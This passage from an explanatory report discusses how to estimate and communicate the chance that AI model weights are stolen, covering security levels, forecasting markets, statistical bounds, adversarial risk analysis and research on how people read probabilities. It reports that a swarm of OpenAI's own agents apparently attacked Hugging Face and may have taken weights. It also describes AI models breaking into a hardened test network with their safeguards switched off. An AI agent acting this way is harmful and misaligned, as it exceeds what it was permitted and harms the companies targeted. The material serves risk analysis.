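RAND defines its security levels with words such as "likely", which Dean replaced with a number. In his version, a company reaches a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months.

A participant in an online forum discussion gave a different number for what he called "state-proof" security, which he said corresponded roughly to RAND's SL5. He used the term to mean that a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years, and therefore a 10 to 20 per cent chance of succeeding.

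The attacker seems to do better under the forum definition, but it covers a period twelve times as long. Suppose that a state made twelve two-month attempts in a row against a company that only just met Dean's standard, and that each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success:

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

The state would have a 46 per cent chance of getting the weights within two years, compared with 10 to 20 per cent under the forum definition. To meet the forum definition, the company would have to keep the state's chance of success in each two-month period between 0.9 and 1.8 per cent. Repeated attempts by the same people against the same defences would not be fully independent, so 46 per cent is probably too high. Even so, the two definitions of the top level differ enough that a company could meet one and fail the other.

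Another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could meet the forum standard. He argued that no set of measures would give a file in daily use 80 per cent protection over two years if the Chinese state made the attack a top priority. He added that companies would refuse to isolate their systems as strictly as RAND describes. If he is right, no developer will have "state-proof" security.

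These numbers specify what a security level should mean. They don't estimate how likely a theft is or show whether any company has reached the level. A director who hears that her company is "at SL5" should ask which definition the speaker is using, who checked that the company meets it, and how long the protection has to last.

### Forecasting websites

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, people submit probabilities for events and the site combines them. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability. Both sites can attract people who follow a subject closely, and both publish the rules for deciding how each question resolves. But the quality of a forecast depends on how many people take part and how carefully they think, and few people have taken part in questions about weight theft.

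Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available...* (2022) is a rare example with a known result. It asked in May 2022 whether, by the start of 2023, a leak or hack would make public the weights of OPT-175B, a large language model that Meta shared only with approved researchers. The 57 forecasters gave a median probability of 1 per cent, and no such leak occurred. The mean was 3.4 per cent, so a few forecasters must have thought a leak much more likely than the rest.

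Two months after that question closed, somebody leaked LLaMA, which Meta had shared on similar terms. The 1 per cent may still have been a good forecast for OPT-175B, but readers would have been badly misled if they took it as the general chance that a model shared this way would leak. LLaMA came in much smaller versions that ran on cheaper hardware, which probably made a leaked copy more attractive.

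A more recent forecast is about theft by AI systems themselves. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that in July 2026 a swarm of its own agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 9 September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 7 per cent chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the agents also took weights belonging to OpenAI (*Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...*). The agents could have taken weights without anyone confirming it in time, so if the forecasters are right, the chance that they took any is higher than 7 per cent.

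Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier...* comes closer to what most people mean by weight theft. It covers any theft or leak from a leading developer before 2030, but only six people had made a forecast by December 2024. The page also displayed 65% and 57%, which could be mistaken for the crowd's view, but they were labelled "Your forecast of Crowd Median" and "Your forecast" and appear to be entries in a form for the visitor to fill in. A related question, Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated...*, concerns how much computation went into the largest stolen model, and had no forecasts at that time.

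Small differences in a question's rules can matter a great deal. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights...*, a question on Manifold, requires both the theft and the public accusation to come before 2030. The accusation must name Russian actors, so "state-sponsored hackers" would not be enough. Theft by an employee counts if it was done for Russia, but not if it was done purely for money. An unfinished model also counts if it was at least 70 per cent of the way through training and would have used more than 10²⁶ calculations by the end. Someone sure that Russia will steal a model could still reasonably bet on "no", because governments often take years to name an attacker and sometimes never do.

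Manifold's question about whether one of four leading developers will announce a theft by the end of 2026 has similar limits. During 2026, one trader reported betting on "no" at close to even odds, which the trader thought made an announcement look much too likely. Because Manifold uses play money, traders have only a weak reason to correct a price like that, and a few enthusiastic traders can move a small market a long way. A journalist quoting a market should therefore check how many people have traded in it and when, and read the full rules as well as the headline.

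### Which estimates can be compared

| Source | Event | Actor | Period | Conditions | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | One method of attack brings the attacker closer to the weights | Each of five classes | One operation | The victim has basic protection (SL1) | Score of 1 to 5 | 2024 |
| Murray and colleagues | Losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks, not weight theft | Amateurs to top-level states | One year | Attackers have full use of the AI | Dollar losses | December 2025 |
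| Dean, scenario | Theft of the leading American model | China | Early 2027 | The two countries race | No probability | April 2025 |
| Dean, definition | Theft of a leading model's weights | The class that matches the level | Under two months | Someone tries, and the company only just meets the level | 5% | April 2025 |
| Forum definition of "state-proof" | Theft of the weights | China, as a top priority | Two years | China tries, and the company meets the standard | 10–20% | 2024 or later |
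| Metaculus | A leak or hack makes OPT-175B public | Anyone | May to December 2022 | None | 1% | 2022 |
| Metaculus | Confirmation that AI agents took OpenAI weights | OpenAI's own agents | Before 2027 | None | 7% | September 2026 |
| Manifold | One of four companies announces a theft by cyberattack | Any attacker | By the end of 2026 | None | Close to even odds, by one trader's account | 2026 |

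Dean's 5 per cent and the forum's 10 to 20 per cent are the easiest estimates to compare, provided that both cover the same length of time and Dean's figure is the one for level 5. Each is then the chance that a top-level state would succeed if it tried to steal model weights from a company with the strongest protection.

The 7 per cent on Metaculus and the even odds on Manifold are compatible because the two questions concern different events. A theft by Chinese spies could make Manifold's question resolve to "yes" but would have no bearing on what OpenAI's agents did in July. The 1 per cent from 2022 concerns a single older model over eight months, so it can't be used to show that the danger has grown since then.

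A board would probably most like to know the chance that somebody steals its best model in the next year or two, whether or not anyone finds out, and none of these figures gives that. To get from the forum definition to a figure for theft by China, the directors would need to estimate how likely China is to make a top-priority attempt and how good their own defences are. Suppose they put the chance of an attempt over two years at 50 per cent. If the company is state-proof, with a 15 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds, the chance of theft is 7.5 per cent. If its defences are only good enough to stop criminals, and a state would succeed 70 per cent of the time, the chance is 35 per cent. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two results comes entirely from the quality of the company's defences, which an outside forecaster usually can't inspect.

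## Why are security probabilities so uncertain?

The chance of weight theft is harder to estimate than the chance of rain. A weather forecaster can learn from thousands of past days, finds out every evening whether she was right, and doesn't affect the weather by forecasting it. Someone who estimates the chance of weight theft has none of these advantages. The record of past thefts is short and may be incomplete. Attackers look for the weakest point, and their tools improve within months. A published warning can also prompt repairs that prevent a theft, which makes the warning look wrong.

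### A short record

Suppose that four developers have each held valuable models for five years, that nobody has stolen one, and that any theft would have come to light. That makes 20 developer-years without a theft. If the true chance of theft were 14 per cent a year for each developer, a record this clean would still turn up about one time in 20. Statisticians find that rate by asking which yearly chance makes 20 quiet years exactly 5 per cent likely:

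1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14

The 14 per cent figure is an upper bound at 95 per cent confidence, not an estimate of the rate, and a rate of 1 per cent fits the record much better. But the industry's clean record rules out only rates above 14 per cent a year, so it doesn't prove that a developer is safe. At 14 per cent a year, a developer would be more likely than not to lose its weights within five years. Bringing the bound down to 1 per cent would take about 300 developer-years without a theft, or 75 years for four developers.

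Some rare events are easier to estimate. RMS, a company that models catastrophes for insurers, observed that analysts could put moderately confident figures on giant meteorite strikes, while terrorism's short record made insurers cautious. Astronomers can count asteroids and craters and rely on laws of physics that don't change, but analysts of weight theft have nothing similar to count.

A forecaster need not rely on those 20 developer-years alone. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary year with a theft and one without, which gives 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent a year. Another forecaster might instead add 100 company-years from other technology firms, in which thieves took the most valuable source code once, and get 1 in 120, or 0.8 per cent. The two estimates differ more than fivefold only because of what each forecaster added to the record, so a director should ask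 what was added.

### Thefts that nobody notices

The bound of 14 per cent assumed that developers would notice every theft. If they notice only half, the same record is compatible with rates up to 28 per cent.

Undetected theft also limits what one company can learn from its own quiet year. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone has already copied a developer's weights. The developer's systems would notice half of such thefts, and they have raised no alarm. To see what she should now believe, imagine 100 developers in the same position. Twenty have lost their weights, and ten of those have had an alarm. The other ten have not, and neither have the 80 developers that suffered no theft (assuming no false alarms). So 90 developers have heard nothing, and ten of them are victims:

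P(theft, given no alarm) = (0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80) = 0.11

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. If the systems catch only one theft in ten, 18 of the 20 victims hear nothing, and the probability of theft given no alarm is 18 out of 98, or 18 per cent. The adviser has learned almost nothing, because the probability was 20 per cent to begin with.

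| Share of thefts that raise an alarm | Chance of a theft, given no alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| None | 20% |

A developer can find out roughly which row it is in by hiring people to copy a dummy file of the same size and seeing whether its staff notice. If they notice eight staged thefts out of ten, a year without alarms should lower the adviser's 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. But hired testers are probably easier to catch than a foreign intelligence service, so a good result is more reassuring about criminals than about states.

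### An opponent who chooses

Rust doesn't search a power station for its weakest pipe, but a burglar may try every window. Suppose there are ten separate routes to a developer's weights, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. A thief who picks one route at random has a 5 per cent chance of success. A patient thief who can test all ten without being caught, and then use whichever is open, succeeds if there is a flaw in any of them:

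1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Attackers can change their methods, which also makes it hard to estimate how much a safeguard helps. If 60 per cent of past break-ins relied on stolen passwords, a company that makes stolen passwords useless will reduce its risk by less than 60 per cent, because some thieves will switch to the next easiest method.

Specialists in terrorism argued for years over whether ordinary risk methods could handle it. Probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers developed for systems such as nuclear reactors, splits an accident into a chain of events and gives each event a probability. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, pointed out that governments and businesses had relied on it for more than 30 years in fields such as industrial safety and medicine, but acknowledged that its use for terrorism was new and controversial.

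The US Department of Homeland Security had applied the method to bioterrorism, treating terrorists' decisions as chance events and asking experts for their probabilities. In 2008, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, objected that terrorists plan and adapt. It advised the department to correct this and other faults before basing decisions on the assessment. In a second review in 2010, the council judged the department's risk analysis adequate for natural disasters but not for terrorism.

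Barry Ezell and several colleagues defended the method, arguing that intelligence analysts study terrorist groups closely and so can allow for what terrorists know when estimating the chance of each attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that even good analysts can misjudge these chances, because the attacker acts on different information. Suppose an analyst gives a 2 per cent chance to an attack through a particular server. Her estimates may be well calibrated over hundreds of servers. But if an employee has told a foreign intelligence service that this server is unguarded, her 2 per cent is a poor guide to what the service will do.

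Ezell complained that his critics had merely "repackaged" limitations that he and his colleagues had already identified. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that he had not refuted any of their technical points. They added that asking analysts to guess what an attacker knows could be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts don't.

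Their objection is strongest against estimates of what an attacker will decide to do, and weaker against estimates of whether a particular attack would work, since a developer can hire people to try it. For weight theft, this makes the chance that an attempt would succeed easier to study than the chance that someone will make one. Even then, testing randomly chosen routes will underestimate the chance of success for a thief who has found one that works.

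Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that work tolerably well against many possible attackers, instead of tuning them to one set of probabilities. For example, a strict limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights makes theft over the network harder, whether the thief got in through a stolen password, a bribed employee or a supplier.

Adversarial risk analysis still uses probabilities, but derives them from a model of the attacker's choices. The analyst describes what an attacker might want, know and be able to afford, with a range for each. A computer picks one possible attacker from those ranges, works out which option would suit that attacker best, and repeats this thousands of times. If 300 of 1,000 simulated attackers choose to bribe an employee, 100 go through a supplier and 600 leave the company alone, the chance of an attempt is 40 per cent. The analyst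 can then add stricter checks on employees to the model and see how many of the 300 give up and how many turn to the supplier. This improves on fixed probabilities, but the answer still depends on the analyst's guesses about attackers, and the method doesn't solve the problem of the secretly unguarded server.

### Attackers whose tools keep improving

Even a long record would help less if attackers have become much more capable since it began. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, tracks one part of this change. It gives models hacking tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time.

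In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government also gave the public in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the tasks would become nearly six times as long at the revised rate, rather than nearly three times. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied.

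These measurements are rough. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI does not claim that the trend predicts the future. But leaving out any single model's result moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, reports that those two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to "remain a challenge for much longer", according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis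 autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, but progress still exceeded them.

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). RAND's 2024 description of attackers gave even amateurs a budget of up to $1,000. A budget is therefore a worse guide to an attacker's skill than it was in 2024, especially if models with similar abilities become free to download. AISI thinks that could happen in 2027, Fakti.bg reports. The result doesn't show that amateurs can now break into a well-defended company, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models it tested from helping with attacks.

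The test was also easier than a real theft in some ways. The simulated company had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models had to recover one administrator's password data, which is much easier than copying terabytes of weights unnoticed. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC urged organisations to review any cyber risk assessments they made in 2025 or earlier.

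Nobody knows how to convert these results into a yearly chance of weight theft. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so it is debatable whether the models make theft more or less likely. The invented example below shows how much this matters over five years. All three developers start with a 2 per cent chance of theft in the first year.

| What happens to the yearly chance | Chance of at least one theft in five years |
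|---|---|
| It halves every year | 4% |
| It stays at 2% | 10% |
| It doubles every year | 51% |

The three cases are identical in the first year, which is a good reason to keep forecasts short. A forecaster can be more confident in a figure for the next six months than in one for the next five years, and can revise it when a much stronger model appears. Short forecasts will not help a developer that has to decide now on a building or security system it will use for ten years.

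### Warnings that change the outcome

Suppose reviewers tell a company's directors there is a 20 per cent chance that its model weights will be stolen this year. In response, the directors cut the internet connection to the servers that hold the weights, and the chance falls to 4 per cent. The year passes without a theft. The warning may have been accurate when the reviewers gave it, but somebody who finds it later concludes that they exaggerated.

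A reassuring forecast can raise the chance of a theft. Directors who hear "1 per cent", for example, may cancel a security upgrade. A public forecast that identifies a weak point could also attract thieves to it.

A reviewer who exaggerated can also use this explanation, claiming that his warning saved the company. The best protection is to record beforehand that the risk is 20 per cent if the servers stay connected and 4 per cent if they don't. Each company can test only one of these figures, but results from many companies, some of which act on the warning and some of which don't, can show whether the reviewers' figures were about right.

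### A survey of nuclear experts, looked back on

Richard Lugar, an American senator who had co-founded a programme to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, asked 132 experts how likely a nuclear attack was and received 85 replies (Lugar, 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*). The median answer was a 20 per cent chance of an attack with a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years, and the average was 29.2 per cent. One respondent put the chance at zero and four put it at 100 per cent.

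About 62 per cent of the respondents gave a figure between 10 and 50 per cent. Edieal Pinker, who was studying terror warnings, noted that a figure of 50 per cent would justify five times as much spending on defence as a figure of 10 per cent.

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of the nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks in the survey had happened by 2024. The four experts who had called a nuclear attack within ten years certain were wrong. But the outcome doesn't show that lower estimates were wrong, because an expert who gave a 20 per cent chance of an attack also gave an 80 per cent chance of none. Even Lugar's figure of "as high as 70%" for an attack of any of the four kinds within ten years left a 30 per cent chance of none.

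Even people who follow the subject closely can make this mistake. A writer at Arms Control Wonk, a blog about weapons policy, suggested in 2009 that the survey's five-year estimates would prove valid only if 2010 was gruesome. But Lugar had put the combined five-year risk at up to 50 per cent, which made five quiet years at least as likely as not.

A long enough record can still be strong evidence against an extreme estimate. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20 per cent, though he allowed that it might be 10. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2007) thought the chance was about ten times lower. If the risk had been 20 per cent every year, the chance of no explosion from 2007 to 2024 would have been only about 2 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would have been 71 per cent. Garwin's estimate covered only the coming year, so the later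 record cannot refute it, but a constant 20 per cent risk is hard to believe. The record gives little help in choosing between estimates of 2 per cent and 1 per cent a year.

It is harder to explain why no attack happened. The experts may have been too pessimistic, the world may have been lucky, or the work of securing weapons may have succeeded. Carl Bialik, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, suspected from the start that the experts were too pessimistic, because a greater danger makes their knowledge more valuable. The respondents were not a random sample, since Lugar chose people whose opinions he valued. Of those who answered, 79 per cent thought their country spent too little on preventing the spread of such weapons, and none thought it spent too much. That could mean that they favoured their own field, or that they knew more about the danger than other people did.

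Lugar cautioned that this was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found that most of the documents citing the survey took its results at face value despite his caution. Some also changed what the numbers meant. In the quotations collected by Baxter and colleagues, Pinker turned the 29.2 per cent chance of an attack anywhere in the world into the chance of one on the United States. A blog post for the Homeland Security Digital Library described a "30 to 40 percent increase" in the likelihood of other attacks, when the experts had given the likelihood itself. An estimate of weight theft could be misreported in the same ways, if "at least one developer somewhere" became "this developer" or a 10 per cent chance became a 10 per cent rise.

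Estimates by other specialists were no closer together. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras compared estimates for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism and found that they "differ widely". He still thought these probabilities were worth studying, because the work could produce useful insights even without producing a precise figure.

### Where forecasters have done better

Forecasters do much better when they face many similar questions and soon learn the answers. The psychologist David Mandel and the former intelligence official Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them well calibrated. When the analysts erred, they mostly gave probabilities closer to 50% than their knowledge justified. Many of the forecasts concerned governments and armed groups that plan and keep secrets, so forecasting is not hopeless when there is a thinking opponent. But it is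 usually easier to find out whether such forecasts came true than whether somebody has secretly copied a file.

A closer example from computer security is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which gives each publicly listed software flaw a probability that somebody will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. It learns from many past flaws and from records of real attacks, and anyone with good attack records can check its calibration after a month.

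EPSS covers attacks on anyone who uses the software, whether or not the attacks succeed. A company that has fixed a flaw may face almost no danger from it despite a high score. EPSS also cannot score flaws that only the attacker knows about, and the most capable states are the attackers most likely to have them.

Insurers have another kind of record. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 similar companies against cyberattacks and receives 200 claims in a year. If the claims are independent, the yearly chance of a claim is almost certainly between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent, a far narrower range than the 0 to 14 per cent for 20 developer-years without a theft. In practice, one flaw in a popular program can produce hundreds of claims at once, so a careful insurer would allow for a wider range. Claims also cover only the losses that customers notice and have insured. If a spy secretly copies a company's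 weights, the company's own copy still works, so it notices no loss and files no claim.

These records are most useful for the early steps of a theft, such as getting into a company's network through a known flaw or a stolen password. An analyst can base estimates of those steps on data and update them every month, but still has to rely on judgement for the later steps, such as whether the intruder could reach the weights and copy them unnoticed.

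## How do non-experts read a probability, and which formats help?

People can misunderstand a probability even when the number is accurate. Researchers have studied these mistakes mostly with weather forecasts, election forecasts and medical information. For some of these mistakes, they have tested a format that helps.

### A percentage of what?

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what a forecast with a 30 per cent chance of rain means. The survey offered three answers: it will rain in 30 per cent of the region, for 30 per cent of the time, or on 30 per cent of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the last answer, which is correct, compared with between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities. The Europeans most often chose "30 per cent of the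 time", and they rated the correct answer the least appropriate of the three.

Someone who thinks the percentage is the share of hours or districts that will get rain believes rain is certain. When people explained the forecast in their own words, some in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. American students also struggled when the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues questioned 450 of them. The journalist Begley quotes Joslyn as saying that only about half of people understand a "20 per cent chance of rain".

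Familiarity with chance-of-rain forecasts helped only a little. Dutch forecasters had published chances of rain since 1975, while the Greek mass media did not report them, yet most people in both Amsterdam and Athens chose a wrong answer. People who had been exposed to these forecasts for more of their lives were more likely to answer correctly, but the correlation was only 0.2.

People could misread a "5 per cent chance of weight theft" in the same way. They might think that thieves would get 5 per cent of the file, that 5 per cent of attempts succeed, or that 5 per cent of experts expect a theft.

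Non-experts may also be unsure which event the number describes. Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss a 1980 study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Asked about a 30 per cent chance of rain, 39 per cent correctly said that it applied to any particular point in the forecast area, such as their own house, but 56 per cent thought it was the chance of rain somewhere in the area. The equivalent mistake with weight theft would be to confuse the chance that one named developer loses its weights with the chance that at least one developer does. If four developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one would lose them would be about 19 per cent.

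The obvious remedy is to state what the percentage refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest telling people that it rains on three out of ten occasions when meteorologists make this forecast, and that the figure does not refer to where, how long or how heavily it will rain. They did not test this wording. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write information for patients, gives similar advice. It recommends writing that 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes each year, rather than that "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because only the first wording specifies the people and the period.

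Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 per cent chance of a sexual problem. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of their own sexual encounters. Patients seemed more at ease when he said that three to five of every ten patients had such a problem. This is one doctor's experience, not an experiment, but it shows how long a misunderstanding can go unnoticed when nobody asks people what they think a number means.

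### Fifty per cent as "no idea"

When people have to state a probability themselves, a surprising number say 50 per cent. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, concluded from two studies that some of them say it to mean they have no idea. The excess of 50s disappeared when people answered on a scale that showed the possible responses.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asked whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know. People who had answered 50 per cent were more likely than others to say they didn't know. When people said they didn't know, their answers were also less closely linked to their age and illnesses, which suggests that these answers were less informative.

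In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, the largest test of a remedy, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked 5,366 Dutch adults 18 questions, mostly about health. They randomly assigned each person to type a number, click on a line running from 0 to 100 per cent, or click on a line that then magnified the chosen area. The plain line cut the share of 50 per cent answers by 10 percentage points. The effect size was 0.78, meaning the difference was about three-quarters of the typical variation between people.

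Part of that improvement came from the computer storing clicks to two decimal places, so that a click at 50.13 no longer counted as 50. After the researchers rounded every answer to a whole number, the reduction was 4 points and the effect size was 0.26, which is small. The plain line helped people with weaker number skills most, and it did not make the answers a less accurate guide to people's health or behaviour.

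These experiments are about the probabilities people give, so they matter to anyone who polls the public or a board about weight theft. If 30 people out of 100 answer "50 per cent" because they have no idea, and the other 70 say 5 per cent, the average is 18.5 per cent. A pollster can reduce this distortion by showing a scale, offering "I don't know" as an answer and reporting the median, which is 5 per cent in this example.

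Readers may take a forecast of 50 per cent to mean that the forecaster has no idea. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in which readers' interpretations moved towards 50 per cent less often when they saw numbers than when they saw only words. A forecaster who does mean 50 per cent can prevent confusion by adding that a theft is as likely as not and by saying what the estimate is based on.

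### Chances below a half

Some people treat any chance below 50 per cent as a prediction that the event won't happen. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists turned his percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain". On average, the people the researchers surveyed would take an umbrella on an hour's errand only if the chance of rain was 50 per cent or slightly higher.

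When the less likely event happens, people may blame the forecaster. In 2016 the website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump about a 29 per cent chance of winning the American presidential election, and many people called the forecast wrong when he won. But events with a 29 per cent chance should happen more than a quarter of the time.

A director who waits to act until theft is "more likely than not" could make an expensive mistake. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million, it pays for itself on average whenever the chance of that loss is above 2 per cent. It may help to tell directors how high the chance must be for a precaution to be worth buying, and how the estimate compares.

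Election forecasts also lead people to confuse a probability with a margin. A candidate forecast to get 53 per cent of the vote may have a 77 per cent chance of winning, if such forecasts typically miss by about four points. Someone who mistakes the 77 per cent for a share of the vote will expect a landslide. In experiments on American election forecasts, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020, *Projecting Confidence*) found that giving a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by also giving the expected share of the vote.

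A stated chance of stopping an attack can mislead in the same way. If a developer says it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping out a criminal gang, people may imagine that its defences are far stronger than the gang. The defences may be only slightly stronger, and then a modest improvement in the gang's tools would sharply lower that chance. Security has no exact equivalent of a vote share, but the developer could also say how much more capable an attacker would have to be before the defences would probably fail.

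### Very small chances

People sometimes round a very small chance down to zero. In the Dutch experiment, people who typed in their own number often answered 0 per cent. The plain line cut the share of such answers by 9 percentage points, even after rounding.

People may react strongly to even a tiny chance of an outcome that frightens them. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock.

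| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid a $20 penalty | Median payment to avoid a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

People paid to avoid the penalty roughly in proportion to its probability, but they paid almost as much to avoid a 1 per cent chance of the shock as a 99 per cent chance. Model theft could produce either reaction. Someone who thinks of it as a company losing property may ignore a 1 per cent chance, while someone who imagines the thieves using the model to attack hospitals may react almost the same way to a 1 per cent chance as to a 20 per cent chance.

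Pictures may help people notice differences in probability. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people judged the chances of breast cancer and high blood pressure from either icons or written frequencies. Those who saw icons found the information easier to understand and responded more to changes in the probability. Format had a moderate effect on ratings of difficulty, explaining about 8 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained.

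Stating a small chance over a longer period can also make people take it seriously. A steady 1 per cent chance each year becomes 18 per cent over 20 years. A 20-year figure for weight theft would be unreliable, but a five-year figure alongside the yearly one might have the same effect.

### How the format changes people's reactions

The largest body of evidence on formats comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a series of reviews of experiments on health statistics. Its search found 316 articles on communicating probabilities, published up to 2020. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) draws on 161 of them. It reports 466 findings on how the format of a single probability affects how large it seems, how people feel about it and what they do.

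The researchers graded the evidence for each effect as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient, according to how credible and consistent the findings were. An effect with "strong" evidence is well established but not necessarily large. A format that makes a chance seem larger doesn't necessarily give people a more accurate idea of it.

The table applies some of their results to a 5 per cent chance.

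| Format | How large the chance seems | Evidence | Effect on what people intend to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 in 20" instead of "5%" | Larger | Strong | Stronger reaction (moderate evidence) |
| "5 in 100" instead of "5%" | The same | Strong | Unclear |
| A grid of 100 icons, 5 of them coloured, instead of a number | Smaller | Strong | Unclear |
| Only the 5 coloured icons, instead of "5 in 100" | Larger | Strong | Unclear |
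| A bar chart instead of a grid of icons | Larger | Moderate | No difference (moderate evidence) |
| "5% chance of harm" instead of "95% chance of no harm" | Larger | Moderate | Less willing to accept the risk (strong evidence) |
| The number plus stories of people who were harmed | Larger | Moderate | More influenced by the harm (moderate evidence) |

Sixteen of the 22 findings on "1 in X" showed that it made a chance seem larger or more worrying, and six showed no effect. The format is also awkward for comparisons, because "1 in 50" is a smaller chance than "1 in 20" but contains a larger number. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) found in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* that people calculate better when the chances have the same second number. "5 in 100" and "2 in 100" are therefore safer for comparing two developers' risks.

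An icon array is a grid of icons that shows both the people affected and those who are not. A full grid shown without the number makes a chance seem smaller than the number alone does. But there is strong evidence that adding a full grid to "5 in 100" doesn't change how large or worrying the chance seems. Someone who wants to inform people without swaying them can therefore print the number and the full grid together. Showing only the icons for the 5 people affected is more likely to alarm readers, because it leaves out the 95 who are not.

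Human figures are easier to remember than blocks. For calculations, people do better with a numbered bar chart than with the chart or the numbers alone. There is little reason to pay for anything more elaborate, because Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that making a graphic interactive doesn't change how people perceive a chance. Their separate commentary is titled *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*.

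Framing means describing the same chance in terms of success or failure. A developer that says "95 per cent chance that the weights stay safe" will probably make a theft seem less likely than a critic who says "5 per cent chance of theft". The evidence for this is only moderate for harmful events, because half of the eight main findings showed no effect. For desirable events, such as a vaccine working, all 11 findings showed that people thought success more likely when they heard the chance of success. Giving both figures, as in "a 5 per cent chance of theft and a 95 per cent chance of none", seems fairer, but Ancker and colleagues did not find enough evidence to say how people respond to it.

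Stories affect people in a similar way. If an article opens with a break-in, such as the one at Fireworks AI, and only later reports a 1 per cent chance of weight theft, readers may think the chance is higher than that. It is less clear that comparisons with other risks help. Showing people the chance of a car accident alongside the chance of an illness, for example, did not change how large the illness risk seemed to them. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* warns that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to choose a comparison that informs people without also persuading them.

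Extra decimal places do more harm than good. One study found that people trusted percentages less when they had two or more decimals, and that longer numbers could make a chance seem larger. People also remembered whole numbers best. The evidence is weak, but a forecaster of weight theft rarely has a good reason to write "4.73 per cent".

### Halving a risk

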